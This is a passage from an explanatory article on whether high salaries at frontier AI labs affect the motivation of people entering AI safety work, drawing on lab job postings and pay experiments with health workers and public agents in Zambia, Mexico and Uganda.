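# Pay and mission in AI safety careers: do high salaries at frontier labs change who enters the field?

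## The question, the pay and the terms

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable AI models. They include Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind. Some of their researchers work to make the models more powerful. Others hold safety roles, which are jobs with the stated purpose of reducing harm from AI systems. People also do safety work at nonprofits, universities and government institutes, usually for much less money.

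That gap in pay worries some people in the field. High salaries might attract applicants who care more about a career than about the risks of AI. They might also make people who arrived very concerned about those risks less concerned, or make people more likely to move later into building more powerful AI. But safety work needs very able people, who have well-paid alternatives, and a person can want the money and still do the job well. Researchers have studied the same worry about pay among health workers, civil servants, teachers, lawyers and scientists, and there are now some cases from the labs themselves.

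### Safety roles and capabilities work

Capabilities work is work whose main purpose is to make AI systems more powerful. Some jobs are clearly either safety or capabilities work. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Misalignment Research* describes a safety role that involves demonstrating how AI systems can go wrong, turning the demonstrations into repeatable tests for things like deception and power-seeking, and investigating why safeguards break. Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability* is also a safety role, on a team that tries to work out how a trained model computes its answers, in the belief that this is the most robust way to make it safe. OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI* is a capabilities role. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, and the team builds AI that speeds up OpenAI's own research and should eventually conduct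 it. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining* is also a capabilities role, since pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

A good deal of work counts as both safety and capabilities work. Post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves, can make it both more useful and better behaved. OpenAI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning* says the person hired will "advance the frontier of AI alignment and capabilities", where alignment means getting a system to do what people intend and RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* (2026) gives the company's post-training the same two purposes. The team in OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* is part of the safety department and aims for "safer, more capable base models". Anthropic's *Research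 Engineer, Reward Models Training* describes reward models, which score a model's answers during training, as a critical part of alignment, but they are also a standard training tool.

Job titles are a poor guide to whether a role is safety or capabilities work. Evaluation is often safety work, but the team in OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments* posting decides what the next agents should be able to do and then builds the training for it. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pre-training* is a capabilities job, though the company hopes to find people for it with "ambitious goals for AI safety".

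All this makes it harder to identify what people in the field fear most about careers at the labs, which is that someone who enters AI for safety reasons will end up in work that mainly makes AI more powerful. This drift into capabilities work could happen on a post-training team without the person changing jobs, so a count of job titles would miss it.

### What the labs pay

Labs pay employees a base salary, sometimes with a cash bonus, plus equity, which means shares or similar rights in the company. Equity vests, meaning the employee owns it only after working at the company for long enough. For example, a researcher who receives $2 million of shares that vest evenly over four years would give up $1.5 million of them by resigning after one year.

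Shares in a private company are also hard to sell, so an employee can own valuable shares and still have only a salary to spend. The company can let staff sell by arranging a tender offer, and Anthropic was preparing one in February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). It can also list on the stock market, which could let staff sell the shares they have earned, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* points out. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public, followed on 26 October. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) put the company's target valuation at $2 trillion. If Anthropic reached that valuation, shares would be worth more than five times what they were at the February offer's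 valuation, leaving aside dilution from new shares, even if the holder's salary had stayed the same.

Both labs also offer donation matching. OpenAI mentions equity, performance bonuses and donation matching in its listing for *Research Engineer / Research Scientist- Personal AGI (Post Training)*, a capabilities job, and uses the same wording in its listing for *Researcher, Multimodal Safety*. Anthropic includes optional matching of equity donations in the benefits for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*.

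The labs print base salary ranges in their job advertisements, so their pay can be compared directly. The table adds two more OpenAI jobs. *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* involves keeping AI agents from harmful actions, and *Software Engineer, RL Training Infra* (2026) involves work on the systems that run training. The months shown are when the advertisements appeared or were online.

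| Lab | Job | Kind of work | Base salary | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Misalignment research | Safety | $295,000–$445,000 | June |
| OpenAI | Automating AI research | Capabilities | $295,000–$445,000 | August |
| OpenAI | RL and reasoning | Both | $295,000–$445,000 | November |
| OpenAI | Software for RL training | Capabilities | $295,000–$445,000 | May |
| OpenAI | Agent safety | Safety | $380,000–$500,000 | September |
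| OpenAI | Multimodal safety | Safety | $380,000–$500,000 | October |
| OpenAI | Post-training for ChatGPT | Capabilities | $380,000–$500,000 | October |
| Anthropic | Alignment science | Safety | $350,000–$500,000 | March |
| Anthropic | Production post-training | Both | $350,000–$500,000 | March |
| Anthropic | Interpretability | Safety | $350,000–$850,000 | June |
| Anthropic | Pre-training | Capabilities | $350,000–$850,000 | June |

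The labs mostly pay safety and capabilities researchers base salaries on the same scale, often to the dollar, but there are exceptions. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* has the familiar ceiling of $445,000 but a floor of $250,000. At Anthropic, the ranges still differed by team in January 2026. Its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* role offered $315,000 to $340,000, while pre-training engineers were offered $340,000 to $425,000, so the top alignment salary was 20% below the top pre-training one. But *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, also a safety role at Anthropic, had the highest ceiling of the three at $560,000, so even then safety roles did not generally pay less. Ordinary engineering can pay less than safety or capabilities research. Fore found Anthropic offering staff software engineers $320,000 to $405,000 in August.

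The big gap in this evidence is equity. The advertisements promise it without giving amounts, and a lab could offer two people the same salary but very different numbers of shares. Equity can easily be worth more than salary. Lutz (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam*, reported that stock and bonuses could double or triple base pay at Meta, though *Fortune* used generative AI for the first draft of that article, so the figure should be treated as rough. If capabilities researchers get much bigger grants than safety researchers, their total pay is less equal than the table shows. The advertisements give no sign of such a difference, but they can't rule it out.

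If the salary ranges for safety and capabilities work are as equal as they appear, high pay is a reason to join a lab but not to choose safety over capabilities once there. A safety researcher who moves to a capabilities team gets no better salary range, so base pay is a weak explanation for such moves. Money should matter instead when someone compares a lab's offer with one from a nonprofit, a university or a government.

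A person who mainly wants to work at a frontier lab also has good reason to take whatever job they can get there, and that may be a safety job. OpenAI tells applicants for its agent safety team that they need no earlier safety experience, and welcomes people who only recently came to see the problem as important. Some of those people will be sincere, while others will apply because the job pays $380,000. But for misalignment research, OpenAI wants at least four years in a related field and people who think about these problems "night and day", and Anthropic looks for interpretability researchers who have already done such research. The advertisements don't give the number of applicants and offers for each kind of job, which one would need to know whether safety jobs really are easier to get.

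### Selection, treatment and retention

OpenAI says in *Compensation Analyst, Equity & Executive Compensation* that its pay is meant to "attract, retain, and motivate" people. Those are separate effects, and any of them could produce a lab full of well-paid staff who care little about safety.

A selection effect is a change in who applies, who gets hired or who accepts, caused by what the job offers. Applicants weigh the pay and the mission against their outside option, which is the best other job they could have. Economists have a formal model of this choice, which comes up again with health workers in Zambia. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment that randomly varies the terms of the same job across places, then measures the applicants' prosociality, or how much they value benefits to others. Experimenters measure prosociality with surveys or by seeing how much real money people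 give away.

The results of such an experiment are easy to misread because the share of committed applicants and their number can move in opposite directions. Suppose 100 people apply to a lab at a modest salary, 80 of them mainly for the mission. The lab doubles the salary, and 300 apply, 150 of them mainly for the mission. The share of committed applicants has dropped from 80% to 50%, but their number has nearly doubled. Economists call such a drop in share crowding out, and use the same term when pay weakens one person's motivation. If the lab fills 20 places at random, it can now expect 10 committed hires instead of 16. If it can identify the committed applicants, it can fill all 20 places with them, choosing from 150 rather than 80. The effect of higher pay on who gets hired therefore depends heavily on screening, the employer's attempt to tell mission-driven applicants from the rest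 through interviews, tests or the terms of the job.

Pay may also change people after they are hired. The treatment effect of pay is any change in an employee's motives, beliefs or effort caused by how they are paid. An experimenter could measure it by recruiting everyone on identical terms and then giving half of them an unexpected raise. Nobody has run that experiment at a frontier lab. The natural substitute is to ask researchers about AI risk before and after their shares rise sharply in value, but this can't isolate the effect of pay. Someone who worries less after two years at a lab may have talked themselves out of worrying because of the shares. They may also have learned something or adopted their colleagues' views.

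Retention is about who stays, and the evidence for it is who left, when, and how much unvested equity they gave up. We learn less about a person from a resignation the week after a large block of shares vests than from one the week before. Staying is harder to interpret, because it may reflect commitment or lock-in, where people stay because leaving would forfeit their pay or put it at risk. Retention can also be mistaken for selection. If the most worried people resign and the rest wait for their shares, then after four years the lab looks as if it had hired greedy people, even if every recruit joined for the mission.

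None of these tests can show which motive a person really has, and often the question has no answer. A researcher who would do the job for half the salary still accepts the whole salary. Someone who plans to give most of their salary away wants higher pay because of the mission. Fore, drawing on a report by Axios, describes an Anthropic interview question about how the candidate would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote online that they had answered honestly that this would not make them happy, and that they wanted to do the most good while building a business that lasts, which seems an ordinary mix of motives.

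Researchers also move between labs for reasons other than money and safety. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* lists several, including computing power, influence over what gets built and the freedom to work in their own way. A researcher who turns down a fortune cared more about something else, but that may have been access to more computing power rather than safety.

### Missionaries and mercenaries

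Silicon Valley calls people who work for a company's purpose missionaries and people who work for its pay mercenaries. The terms come from venture capital, where John Doerr, a partner at the firm Kleiner Perkins, made them famous. According to 25iq's *A Half Dozen Reasons Why Venture Capitalists Prefer Missionaries to Mercenaries* (2016), another investor remembers Doerr using them at a conference as early as 1998. Knowledge at Wharton's *Mercenaries vs. Missionaries* records a fuller version from a talk Doerr gave during the dot-com boom. He said that mercenaries are driven by paranoia, sprint, watch their competitors and worry about what they are owed, while missionaries are driven by passion, treat the work as a marathon, watch their customers and want to contribute.

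Doerr was talking about which founders an investor should back. In Doerr's account, missionaries recognise the importance of money but care more about meaning. Speaking to students in Stanford eCorner's *Mercenaries and Missionaries* (2005), Doerr accepted an "interest in making money", as distinct from a lust for it, but predicted that people who start a venture for the money will fail. People later applied the label to employees. Fortune's *In the quest for talent, why Silicon Valley could trump Wall Street* (2014) used it to explain why technology companies might win recruits from banks, and in 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used it in a memo to staff about Meta's offers.

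The phrase now covers several claims that need separate evidence. One is that missionaries do better work. In venture capital, the support for this is mostly a list of successful founders. 25iq names Steve Jobs and Elon Musk as classic missionaries, which leaves out equally devoted founders who went broke. Another claim is that missionaries stay, as the marathon image suggests. The blog's example is Mark Zuckerberg, who at 22 turned down $1 billion from Yahoo for Facebook, saying he would only use the money to start another social network.

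The claim that matters most for AI safety is that missionaries will put the mission before the company. Doerr's list doesn't include it, and it would hardly make sense for a founder like Zuckerberg, whose company was the mission. For a safety researcher the two can conflict, for instance when the company wants to release a model that the researcher thinks is dangerous. A researcher who resigns over that release puts the mission first by leaving. Long service is therefore poor evidence of commitment to safety, and at a lab that is behaving badly it may even be evidence against it.

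## Zambia: career benefits and who became a health worker

In 2010 Zambia's government began hiring community health assistants, a new kind of civil servant who would visit homes in remote areas, give basic care and refer people to clinics. Until then, volunteers for churches and charities had done much of this work. The job had a place on the Ministry of Health's career ladder, and the ministry worried that this would attract able people who cared less about their neighbours. Its director of human resources asked whether the recruits would be "connected to the community".

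In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) used the hiring drive as an experiment to study that question. They followed people from the job advertisement onward, recording who applied, who was hired and how well they did the job, including the health of the children they visited.

### One job, two posters

The researchers randomly split 48 districts into two groups of 24. In one group, the recruitment posters used the line "gain skills and boost your career" and listed nurse and clinical officer among the jobs people could move up to. In the other, the posters used the line "Want to serve your community?" and offered skills for keeping family and neighbours healthy. Both posters had the same layout and entry requirements.

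The ministry trained all the recruits together for a year and told them all the same things about promotion, to separate the career ladder's effect on who applied from its effect on how people worked once hired. Both groups therefore started the same job with the same prospects, so any lasting difference between them should come from who had applied.

To check this, the researchers asked each recruit to spread 50 beans over cards naming possible benefits of the job. On arrival at the training school, recruits from the career districts put 16% of their beans on a good future career, compared with 12% for recruits from the community districts. Nearly two years later the difference had almost vanished, with figures of 16% and 15%.

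One remaining problem is that people who answered the community poster might have worked less hard because they disliked learning that the job was a step towards more senior ones. Ashraf and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain much, because only 4% of the community recruits dropped out during training and the gap in performance didn't shrink over time, but they can't rule it out.

The posters also named no wage, because the government hadn't set one yet. The job ended up paying $290 a month. An entry-level nurse earned $530 and a resident doctor $1,625, according to *Do-gooders and go-getters* (Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee, 2016), an earlier version of the study. Both groups of recruits put very few of their beans on good pay. So the experiment tested the prospect of a better job later rather than a high salary now. Researchers in Mexico and Uganda did vary the pay that applicants expected,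 with conflicting results on motivation. The closest equivalent at a frontier lab would be an advertisement for a safety role that emphasizes how the job will help your career in AI.

### Who applied and who got the job

The ministry received 2,457 applications, more than seven for each position, and 1,585 people came to interviews. The researchers measured talent mainly by final school exam scores, and ambition by the job applicants expected to have in five to ten years. The prosociality score combined two questions. In the first, applicants said whether they saw themselves still in the community in five to ten years. In the second, they looked at pairs of circles labelled "self" and "community", which overlapped to different degrees, and picked the pair that fitted them.

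At each health post, a panel of three local committee members and two health officials then nominated two people. The last row of the table gives the typical result if the panels had drawn names at random.

| | Career posters | Community posters |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewed applicants: exam score | 24.8 | 23.3 |
| Interviewed applicants: aiming for a higher-ranked job | 25% | 19% |
| Interviewed applicants: prosociality | 2.34 | 2.51 |
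| Panels' choices: exam score | 27.2 | 25.6 |
| Panels' choices: aiming for a higher-ranked job | 36% | 25% |
| Panels' choices: prosociality | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| Random choices: prosociality | 2.46 | 2.54 |

The career posters attracted applicants with better exam results and more ambition. The paper's abstract also states without qualification that they attracted less prosocial applicants, but the evidence for this is weak. A gap that large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time if the posters made no difference. In 2016, Ashraf and colleagues had used only the circles question, and found that 84% of applicants in both groups saw their own interests and the community's as almost completely overlapping. The drop in prosociality may therefore depend on how it is measured. Someone who hopes to become a doctor might also expect to leave the village for reasons that have little to do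 with how much they care about it.

Any gap in prosociality among applicants disappeared among the people the panels chose. Panels in both groups of districts favoured the same traits. An applicant with no outstanding trait had a 9% chance of selection. Being among the top three at that health post in exam scores added 15 to 19 percentage points, career ambition added 6 to 11, and being among the top three in prosociality added 3 to 7. Ashraf and colleagues argue that choosing for talent closed the gap, because the ablest applicants were equally prosocial under both posters and only the weaker ones differed. Their data show that pattern, but the estimates are too imprecise to be confident of it. The panels also favoured prosocial people directly, which must have narrowed the gap a little.

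The ministry then replaced 68 of the men the panels had chosen with women from the reserve lists before training began. To measure prosociality, the researchers gave each trainee 25,000 kwacha, about $5 or half a day's pay, and let them privately give any part of it to help poor patients at a local hospital. Trainees from the career districts gave 4,063 kwacha on average, and those from the community districts gave 3,922. Gifts varied so much that a test with about 300 people could have missed a moderate difference, but there is no sign that the career recruits were less generous. Both groups also scored 4.43 out of 5 on a questionnaire about wanting their work to benefit others.

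The career recruits were about as generous as the community recruits, but more of them put their career first. When asked whether serving the community or promoting their career mattered more to them, 14% of the career recruits chose their career, compared with 6% of the community recruits.

### What the workers did

The 307 people who finished training started work in August 2012 and reported each household visit by text message. Over 18 months, the community recruits averaged 319 visits, and the career recruits averaged 94 more (29%). The career recruits also organised 84% more community meetings. They didn't shorten their visits to do this, and they reported working similar hours, so they seem to have organised their time better. This matters because the roads are bad and a typical area has 200 households scattered over 78 square kilometres.

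Communities in the career districts also got healthier, which ambitious workers would find much harder to fake than the activity their superiors count. Births at health centres rose by 30% compared with the community districts, and polio vaccinations rose by 20%. Survey staff with no connection to the ministry visited 738 households and weighed and measured young children. They found that 21% of the children in the community districts were underweight, and that the share was about 5 points, or 25%, lower in the career districts. This last result is borderline, since chance would produce a gap that large between 6% and 11% of the time, depending on the statistical method. The evidence for an average effect across all the health practices and outcomes in the survey is much stronger.

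Better exam results explain only part of the gap in visits. The traits the researchers measured accounted for 44% of it, and the rest came from something that neither the exams nor the questionnaires measured. An employer could not have recruited the same workers by keeping the community poster and raising the exam requirement.

These results suggest that career motives need not ruin mission-driven work when the employer's goals match the interests of the people it serves, as the ministry's did in Zambia. A health worker who wanted promotion and one who wanted to help would both visit more homes. At a frontier lab, the company's goals can conflict with safety, and the experiment did not measure whether people recruited with career benefits would put the mission ahead of their careers.

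### The promotions that mostly didn't come

About 18% of the workers had stopped by the end of the 18 months, whichever poster had recruited them. This is weak evidence about whether ambitious people leave sooner, because workers who quit in the first year had to pay the government back, and nobody could apply for a higher-ranked position until they had served two years.

By 2019, only 5 of the original 307 had applied for higher professional training, and 3 of them had got a place and study leave. People who came for a career mostly kept doing the original job, which is less encouraging if they had little chance to advance. J-PAL's *Recruiting and Motivating Community Health Workers in Zambia*, a summary from a research centre that promotes randomised trials, reports that the ministry adopted the career posters for a national drive to hire 5,000 assistants and had recruited 1,400 by 2018.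 The World Health Organization also cited the study when it recommended career ladders for community health workers. But *Promising careers?*, a critique based on interviews and fieldwork from 2019 and 2020, found that the Zambian government never built a career ladder into the job and that the posters had given recruits "false hope". The critique partly blames the economists for overlooking how reluctant governments are to offer these workers careers.

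Wintrup (2022), in *Health by the people, again?*, interviewed more than 30 of the assistants and found other serious problems, including too little funding and colleagues who often didn't know what the assistants were for. None of this changes the results of the first 18 months, but it means the experiment shows what happens when an employer attracts people by promising a reward, and provides little evidence about people who receive one. Lab employees do receive theirs, and how getting rich affects their views about AI risk is a separate question.

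### Why the ablest applicants might care most

Ashraf and colleagues explain their results with a model of who applies. In its simplest form, a person applies if

pay + mission value > outside option.

Mission value is what the work itself is worth to them, expressed in money. It is the pay they would give up in order to do it. The outside option rises with talent. The rule can also be written as

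mission value > outside option − pay.

The right-hand side is what the person gives up by taking the job. Talented people give up more, so they apply only if they are more prosocial. Talent and prosociality can therefore be correlated among the most talented applicants even if they are unrelated in the population, as assumed in the model.

When pay rises, some very able people apply who wouldn't have before. They are still giving up a lot to take the job, so they care a great deal about the mission. But less able people no longer need to care as much to find the job worthwhile, so some with little interest in the mission apply too. The average commitment of applicants can therefore fall even though the best applicants are no less committed than before.

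The full model in Ashraf and colleagues adds a cost of applying and a chance of rejection, which keep the least able people from applying. It also assumes that, once hired, prosocial people put in more effort and able people achieve more with the same effort. Able people can therefore do more good in the job and get more out of it. The argument requires ability to raise the value of the outside option faster than it raises the value of the job. Under that condition, the most able applicant is also the most prosocial at any level of pay. When pay rises, the new most able applicant is more able than the previous one and just as prosocial.

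In 1951 the economist A. D. Roy analysed how people choose occupations according to what they are good at. In 2005 Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak developed a theory of why people who care about a cause end up working for organisations that share it. The Zambian paper combines these ideas in a model where talent draws people towards other jobs, but they may still choose health work because they care about its mission.

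The experiment is good evidence that career rewards did no harm to hiring in Zambia, but weaker evidence that the model explains why. *Finding the best person for the job* (2020), a summary from the American Economic Association, describes the job as good but no better than typical private-sector jobs. Yet just over half of the people qualified to apply had been out of work or working unpaid in the previous year, and about 70% of the applicants were farmers. For many of them, a government job was probably the best option available. Ashraf and colleagues reply that what matters is the return to talent. Farmers and traders keep whatever extra they produce, while the health workers' wages didn't depend on performance. That is plausible, but in 2016 Ashraf and colleagues found that applicants with top exam scores were about as prosocial as everyone else, whereas the model predicts they should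 be more so.

### A worked example

A made-up example with numbers closer to AI salaries shows how the model behaves as pay rises. It has three groups of 400 people, with low, middle and top talent, whose outside options pay $200,000, $400,000 and $600,000 a year respectively. In each group, mission value is spread evenly from zero to $400,000, so the average person would give up $200,000 a year to do the work. The table shows how many people apply at three levels of pay, and their average mission value in thousands of dollars.

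| Pay | Low talent | Middle talent | Top talent | Everyone who applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 350 apply, mean 225 | 150 apply, mean 325 | nobody | 500 apply, mean 255 |
| $300,000 | 400 apply, mean 200 | 300 apply, mean 250 | 100 apply, mean 350 | 800 apply, mean 237.5 |
| $700,000 | 400 apply, mean 200 | 400 apply, mean 200 | 400 apply, mean 200 | 1,200 apply, mean 200 |

At a salary of $150,000, people in the middle group give up $250,000 a year by taking the job. Only those who value the mission at more than that apply. Their values are spread evenly from $250,000 to $400,000, so the average is $325,000. People in the top group would give up $450,000, which is more than the mission is worth to any of them, so the best applicants the employer can get are the people in the middle group who value the mission at more than $250,000.

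Doubling pay to $300,000 attracts the most committed quarter of the top group, who still give up $300,000 to take the job. Their commitment averages $350,000. The average for the whole pool falls from $255,000 to $237,500, because the raise also attracts less committed people from the lower groups. An employer who hires the best applicants now gets more talent and slightly more commitment, while one who picks at random gets less commitment. Ashraf and colleagues explain what happened in Zambia this way.

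At a salary of $700,000, nobody gives up anything by taking the job, so everyone applies, and applying no longer shows how much someone cares about the mission. The top applicants have an average mission value of $200,000, the same as the population they come from.

Once pay passes $200,000, the average for the top group falls steadily, by $50,000 with every $100,000 raise. It is $300,000 at a salary of $400,000 and $250,000 at a salary of $500,000, and it stops falling at $200,000, when pay reaches $600,000. In the full model, the best applicant after a raise is as committed as the best applicant before it, because the raise always attracts someone even more talented. But once the employer can attract the most talented people there are, a further raise only adds less committed people from that group.

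The 100 committed people in the top group who would have come for $300,000 still apply at $700,000, but so do 300 equally talented people who care less about the mission. Low pay kept those 300 from applying, so the employer didn't have to screen them out. When pay is high, it does, for example with Anthropic's interview questions.

### When pay exceeds the outside option

Applying the model to AI is an inference that nobody has tested at a frontier lab. In the model, choosing the most able applicants also gets you committed ones only if the job pays less than those applicants could earn elsewhere. Labs may well pay more than that.

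Ashraf and colleagues likewise caution that they expect the same result elsewhere only if the job has a well-known social impact, recruiters can recognise ability, and talent earns a lower return in the job than outside it. They call the last condition the most important, because without it all able people would apply, however little they cared. In 2016, they also accepted that some level of pay might attract "callous types", and argued only that reasonable benefits for a health worker's job would not.

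Safety roles at frontier labs differ a lot from the health worker job in Zambia. Anthropic offers alignment scientists up to $500,000 in base salary, plus equity. Someone whose best alternative is a university post or an ordinary programming job gives up no money by accepting, so taking the job is no evidence of commitment. Labs also seem to pay more talented people more, judging by some of their wide salary ranges, while in Zambia all the health workers started on the same wage. If a lab's pay keeps up with what talented people could earn elsewhere, its most talented recruits sacrifice no more than the others, so there is no reason to expect them to care more about the mission.

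This depends on the person, however. A researcher who could make several million dollars a year in finance still gives up a lot to work on alignment for $500,000, so the reasoning from the Zambian study still applies to that person. A single lab can therefore pay the same salary to some safety staff who made a large sacrifice and to others who have never had a better-paid job. To tell them apart, you would need to know what each of them turned down as well as what they earn.

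A low-paying nonprofit has the opposite problem, like the employer offering $150,000 in the example. All of that employer's applicants sacrifice something, but none are from the top group. It could attract top people only if some of them valued the mission at more than $450,000 a year. Some people in AI safety may value it that much, but an organisation that relies on them will struggle to hire many.

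### When the outside option is another lab

Many safety researchers could earn similar pay at a rival lab. Their outside option is then very high, but pay doesn't affect which lab they choose. They join the one whose work they value more, even if only slightly. If both labs double their salaries, that choice stays the same, but the choice between working at either lab and doing anything else changes.

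A lab can pay very high salaries and still have strongly committed staff if a rival pays even more, because choosing the lab then requires a financial sacrifice again. If the lab in the example still pays $700,000 and a rival offers the top group $900,000, choosing the lab means giving up $200,000. The half of the group whose mission values are below $200,000 will leave or never join, and the average mission value among the rest is $300,000. If the rival offers $1 million, the average is $350,000, the same as when the lab paid $300,000 and the outside option was $600,000.

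In this comparison, "mission value" means only how much more a person values the work at one lab than the work at the other. A researcher who is terrified of AI catastrophe but thinks both labs have equally good safety teams has a mission value of zero, and will sensibly take the bigger offer. Moving between two similar safety jobs for money is therefore no sign that someone doesn't care about safety, and turning the money down doesn't prove that they do.

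The same reasoning applies inside a lab. Labs mostly advertise the same salary ranges for safety and capabilities work, so many safety researchers could take a capabilities job at the same lab for the same base salary. Since they give up no advertised pay by choosing safety, their choice shows that they prefer safety work but not how strongly. Someone with a weak preference could easily switch to capabilities for a more interesting project or a better manager, and raising both salaries wouldn't prevent that.

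A lab could make the choice more informative by paying safety researchers less than their colleagues. If preferences were spread as in the example, setting safety salaries $100,000 below capabilities salaries would deter the quarter of the top group who care least about safety, and everyone who stayed would have given up higher pay. But the lab would also lose a quarter of its best candidates for safety roles, some of whom would have done the work well.

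## Mexico, Uganda and Rwanda: advertising different pay

The posters in Zambia advertised a career but didn't mention pay. Experiments in Mexico, Uganda and Rwanda varied the advertised pay, and the effect on applicants' motivation differed. In Mexico, a higher salary attracted more able applicants, who seemed no less public-spirited. In Uganda, leaflets promising higher earnings discouraged some of the women who cared most about the work. In Rwanda, the prospect of a bonus attracted less generous teachers, but their pupils learned at least as much.

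### Mexico: the same job for a third more

In 2011 Mexico's federal government set out to hire 350 community development agents for 167 of the country's poorest municipalities, where drug cartels were a serious concern. The agents would live among the residents, find out which public services were missing and work with local authorities to provide them. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, used this hiring drive to test the effect of salary. They advertised the job in 106 towns and villages, at 5,000 pesos a month (then about $500) in 65 chosen at random and at 3,750 pesos in the other 41. The higher salary was higher than about 80% of wages in the region, and the lower one was higher than about 65%. They offered only one salary in each place so that applicants couldn't pick the better offer.

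The 2,254 people who applied sat a three-hour exam. It included 12 visual puzzles that measure reasoning, a personality questionnaire, and 40 statements on topics such as politics, social justice and self-sacrifice, which give a standard score for public service motivation. Applicants also reported any recent charity work and volunteering, and said how much of an imaginary 50 pesos they would give to a stranger. The table shows the results, with the right-hand column adjusted for differences between regions.

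| | 3,750 pesos | 5,000 pesos |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants per place | 18.1 | 22.8 |
| Monthly wage in previous job (pesos) | 3,480 | 4,299 |
| Puzzles solved, out of 12 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| Had work experience | 46% | 63% |
| Public service motivation (standardised score) | 0 | 0.09 |
| Did charity work in the past year | 61% | 51% |
| Volunteered in the past year | 71% | 70% |
| Imaginary gift to a stranger (pesos) | 23.5 | 23.5 |

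The higher salary clearly attracted more able applicants. It roughly doubled the number of applicants per place who had earned more than 5,500 pesos in their last job, more than either advertised salary. These applicants were also more conscientious and less anxious.

The evidence rules out a large drop in applicants' motivation, but it doesn't establish a rise. Applicants at the higher salary scored slightly better on all six parts of the public service questionnaire, though the overall difference is borderline significant once Dal Bó and colleagues adjust for the number of things they tested. But the share who had done charity work was ten percentage points lower, which is hard to attribute to chance. These applicants were also slightly less likely to belong to a political party. The other measures of behaviour showed either no clear difference or an improvement, and Dal Bó and colleagues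 call the evidence on behaviour mixed.

Applicants also answered these questions while trying to get a job, and nobody told them whether their answers would count. A higher salary gives them more reason to exaggerate how much they care. Dal Bó and colleagues had everyone sign an honour code and found no pattern in the answers that suggested cheating, but a questionnaire is still weaker evidence than a gift of real money.

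Dal Bó and colleagues show that the effect of a higher salary on applicants' motivation depends on how ability and public spirit are related in the population. If they are unrelated, as in the model of the Zambian experiment, a raise lowers applicants' average motivation. If people with better outside options also tend to care more about public service, and the link is strong enough, a raise improves both ability and motivation. The Mexican results fit this second case. Nobody knows which case describes AI researchers, so it is unclear whether a lab that raises salaries should expect less committed applicants.

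### What an elasticity of 2 means

The experiment also measured how many more people the government could hire by paying more. Recruiters ruled out anyone who solved fewer than seven puzzles, then drew names at random from groups sorted by salary and puzzle score. Of the people they picked, 43% took the job at 3,750 pesos a month and 58% took it at 5,000. Few people refused outright at either salary. The rates differed mainly because recruiters, who called three or four weeks after the exam, reached more of the people who had been promised the higher salary. Some of those they couldn't reach had probably found other work.

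Economists summarise this with the elasticity of labour supply, which is the percentage rise in the number of people an employer can hire divided by the percentage rise in pay. The higher salary brought in 26% more applicants, and each person picked was 35% more likely to take the job. Multiplying 1.26 by 1.35 gives about 1.70, so the government could hire about 70% more people for 33% more pay. The unrounded figures give an elasticity of 2.15.

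In a textbook competitive market, this elasticity would be infinite, because an employer who paid slightly less than its rivals would lose everyone. At 2.15, an employer who cuts pay by 1% loses only about 2% of its recruits. This gives it some power to set wages, which economists call monopsony power, but also makes it expensive to grow. Suppose an organisation with this elasticity employs 100 people at $100,000 each. To recruit one more, it has to raise pay by nearly 0.5%, or $465. If everyone gets the raise, the extra person costs about $147,000, of which $46,500 goes to existing staff. An employer can avoid that extra cost by negotiating pay with each person separately.

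The figure of 2.15 is rough. The rise in applications could be due to chance, and Dal Bó and colleagues put the effect of pay on acceptance, for people of a given quality, between 0.36 and 2.95. They also expect the gain to shrink once other employers raise pay. This seriously limits how well the result applies to frontier labs, which compete for the same few people.

Pay made the most difference to jobs that were otherwise unattractive. Among the people recruiters reached, about 80% accepted a post less than 100 kilometres from home at either salary. For posts more than 200 kilometres away, acceptance fell to 25% at the lower salary but stayed near 80% at the higher one. The higher salary also offset most of the deterrent effect of drug violence. Someone uneasy about working at a frontier lab might likewise accept a job there if the pay is high enough, although a moral objection may be harder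 to overcome with pay than a long journey.

Dal Bó and colleagues didn't measure how well the agents did the job. The experiment shows that higher pay attracted people who looked like better candidates, but not whether they achieved more for the communities.

### Uganda: when high pay put people off

BRAC, a large charity that began in Bangladesh, runs a network of community health promoters in Uganda. They visit homes, give health advice, check on pregnant women and new mothers, and sell things like soap and painkillers for a small profit. The job takes about 15 hours a week, usually on top of farming or a small business. Earnings vary widely, so Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, could describe the same job in very different ways.

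According to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, Deserranno randomly assigned one of three leaflets to each of 315 new microfinance groups, made up of women who take out small loans. The advertised pay was at least 7,000 shillings a month (about $2) in one leaflet, up to 30,000 ($9) in another, and up to 200,000 ($59) in the third. The leaflets were otherwise the same.

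The experiment had two parts. In one, 6,845 women read a leaflet and answered questions about either the earnings they expected or what they thought the job was like. In the other, 4,863 women could apply for the job. A BRAC officer came unannounced to a group's meeting, and all the members answered questions about themselves and received the leaflet. Each woman then told the officer in private whether she wanted the job, and the officer appointed one of those who did. Deserranno therefore had some information about the women who didn't apply, while the Mexican researchers had information only about people who came to the exam.

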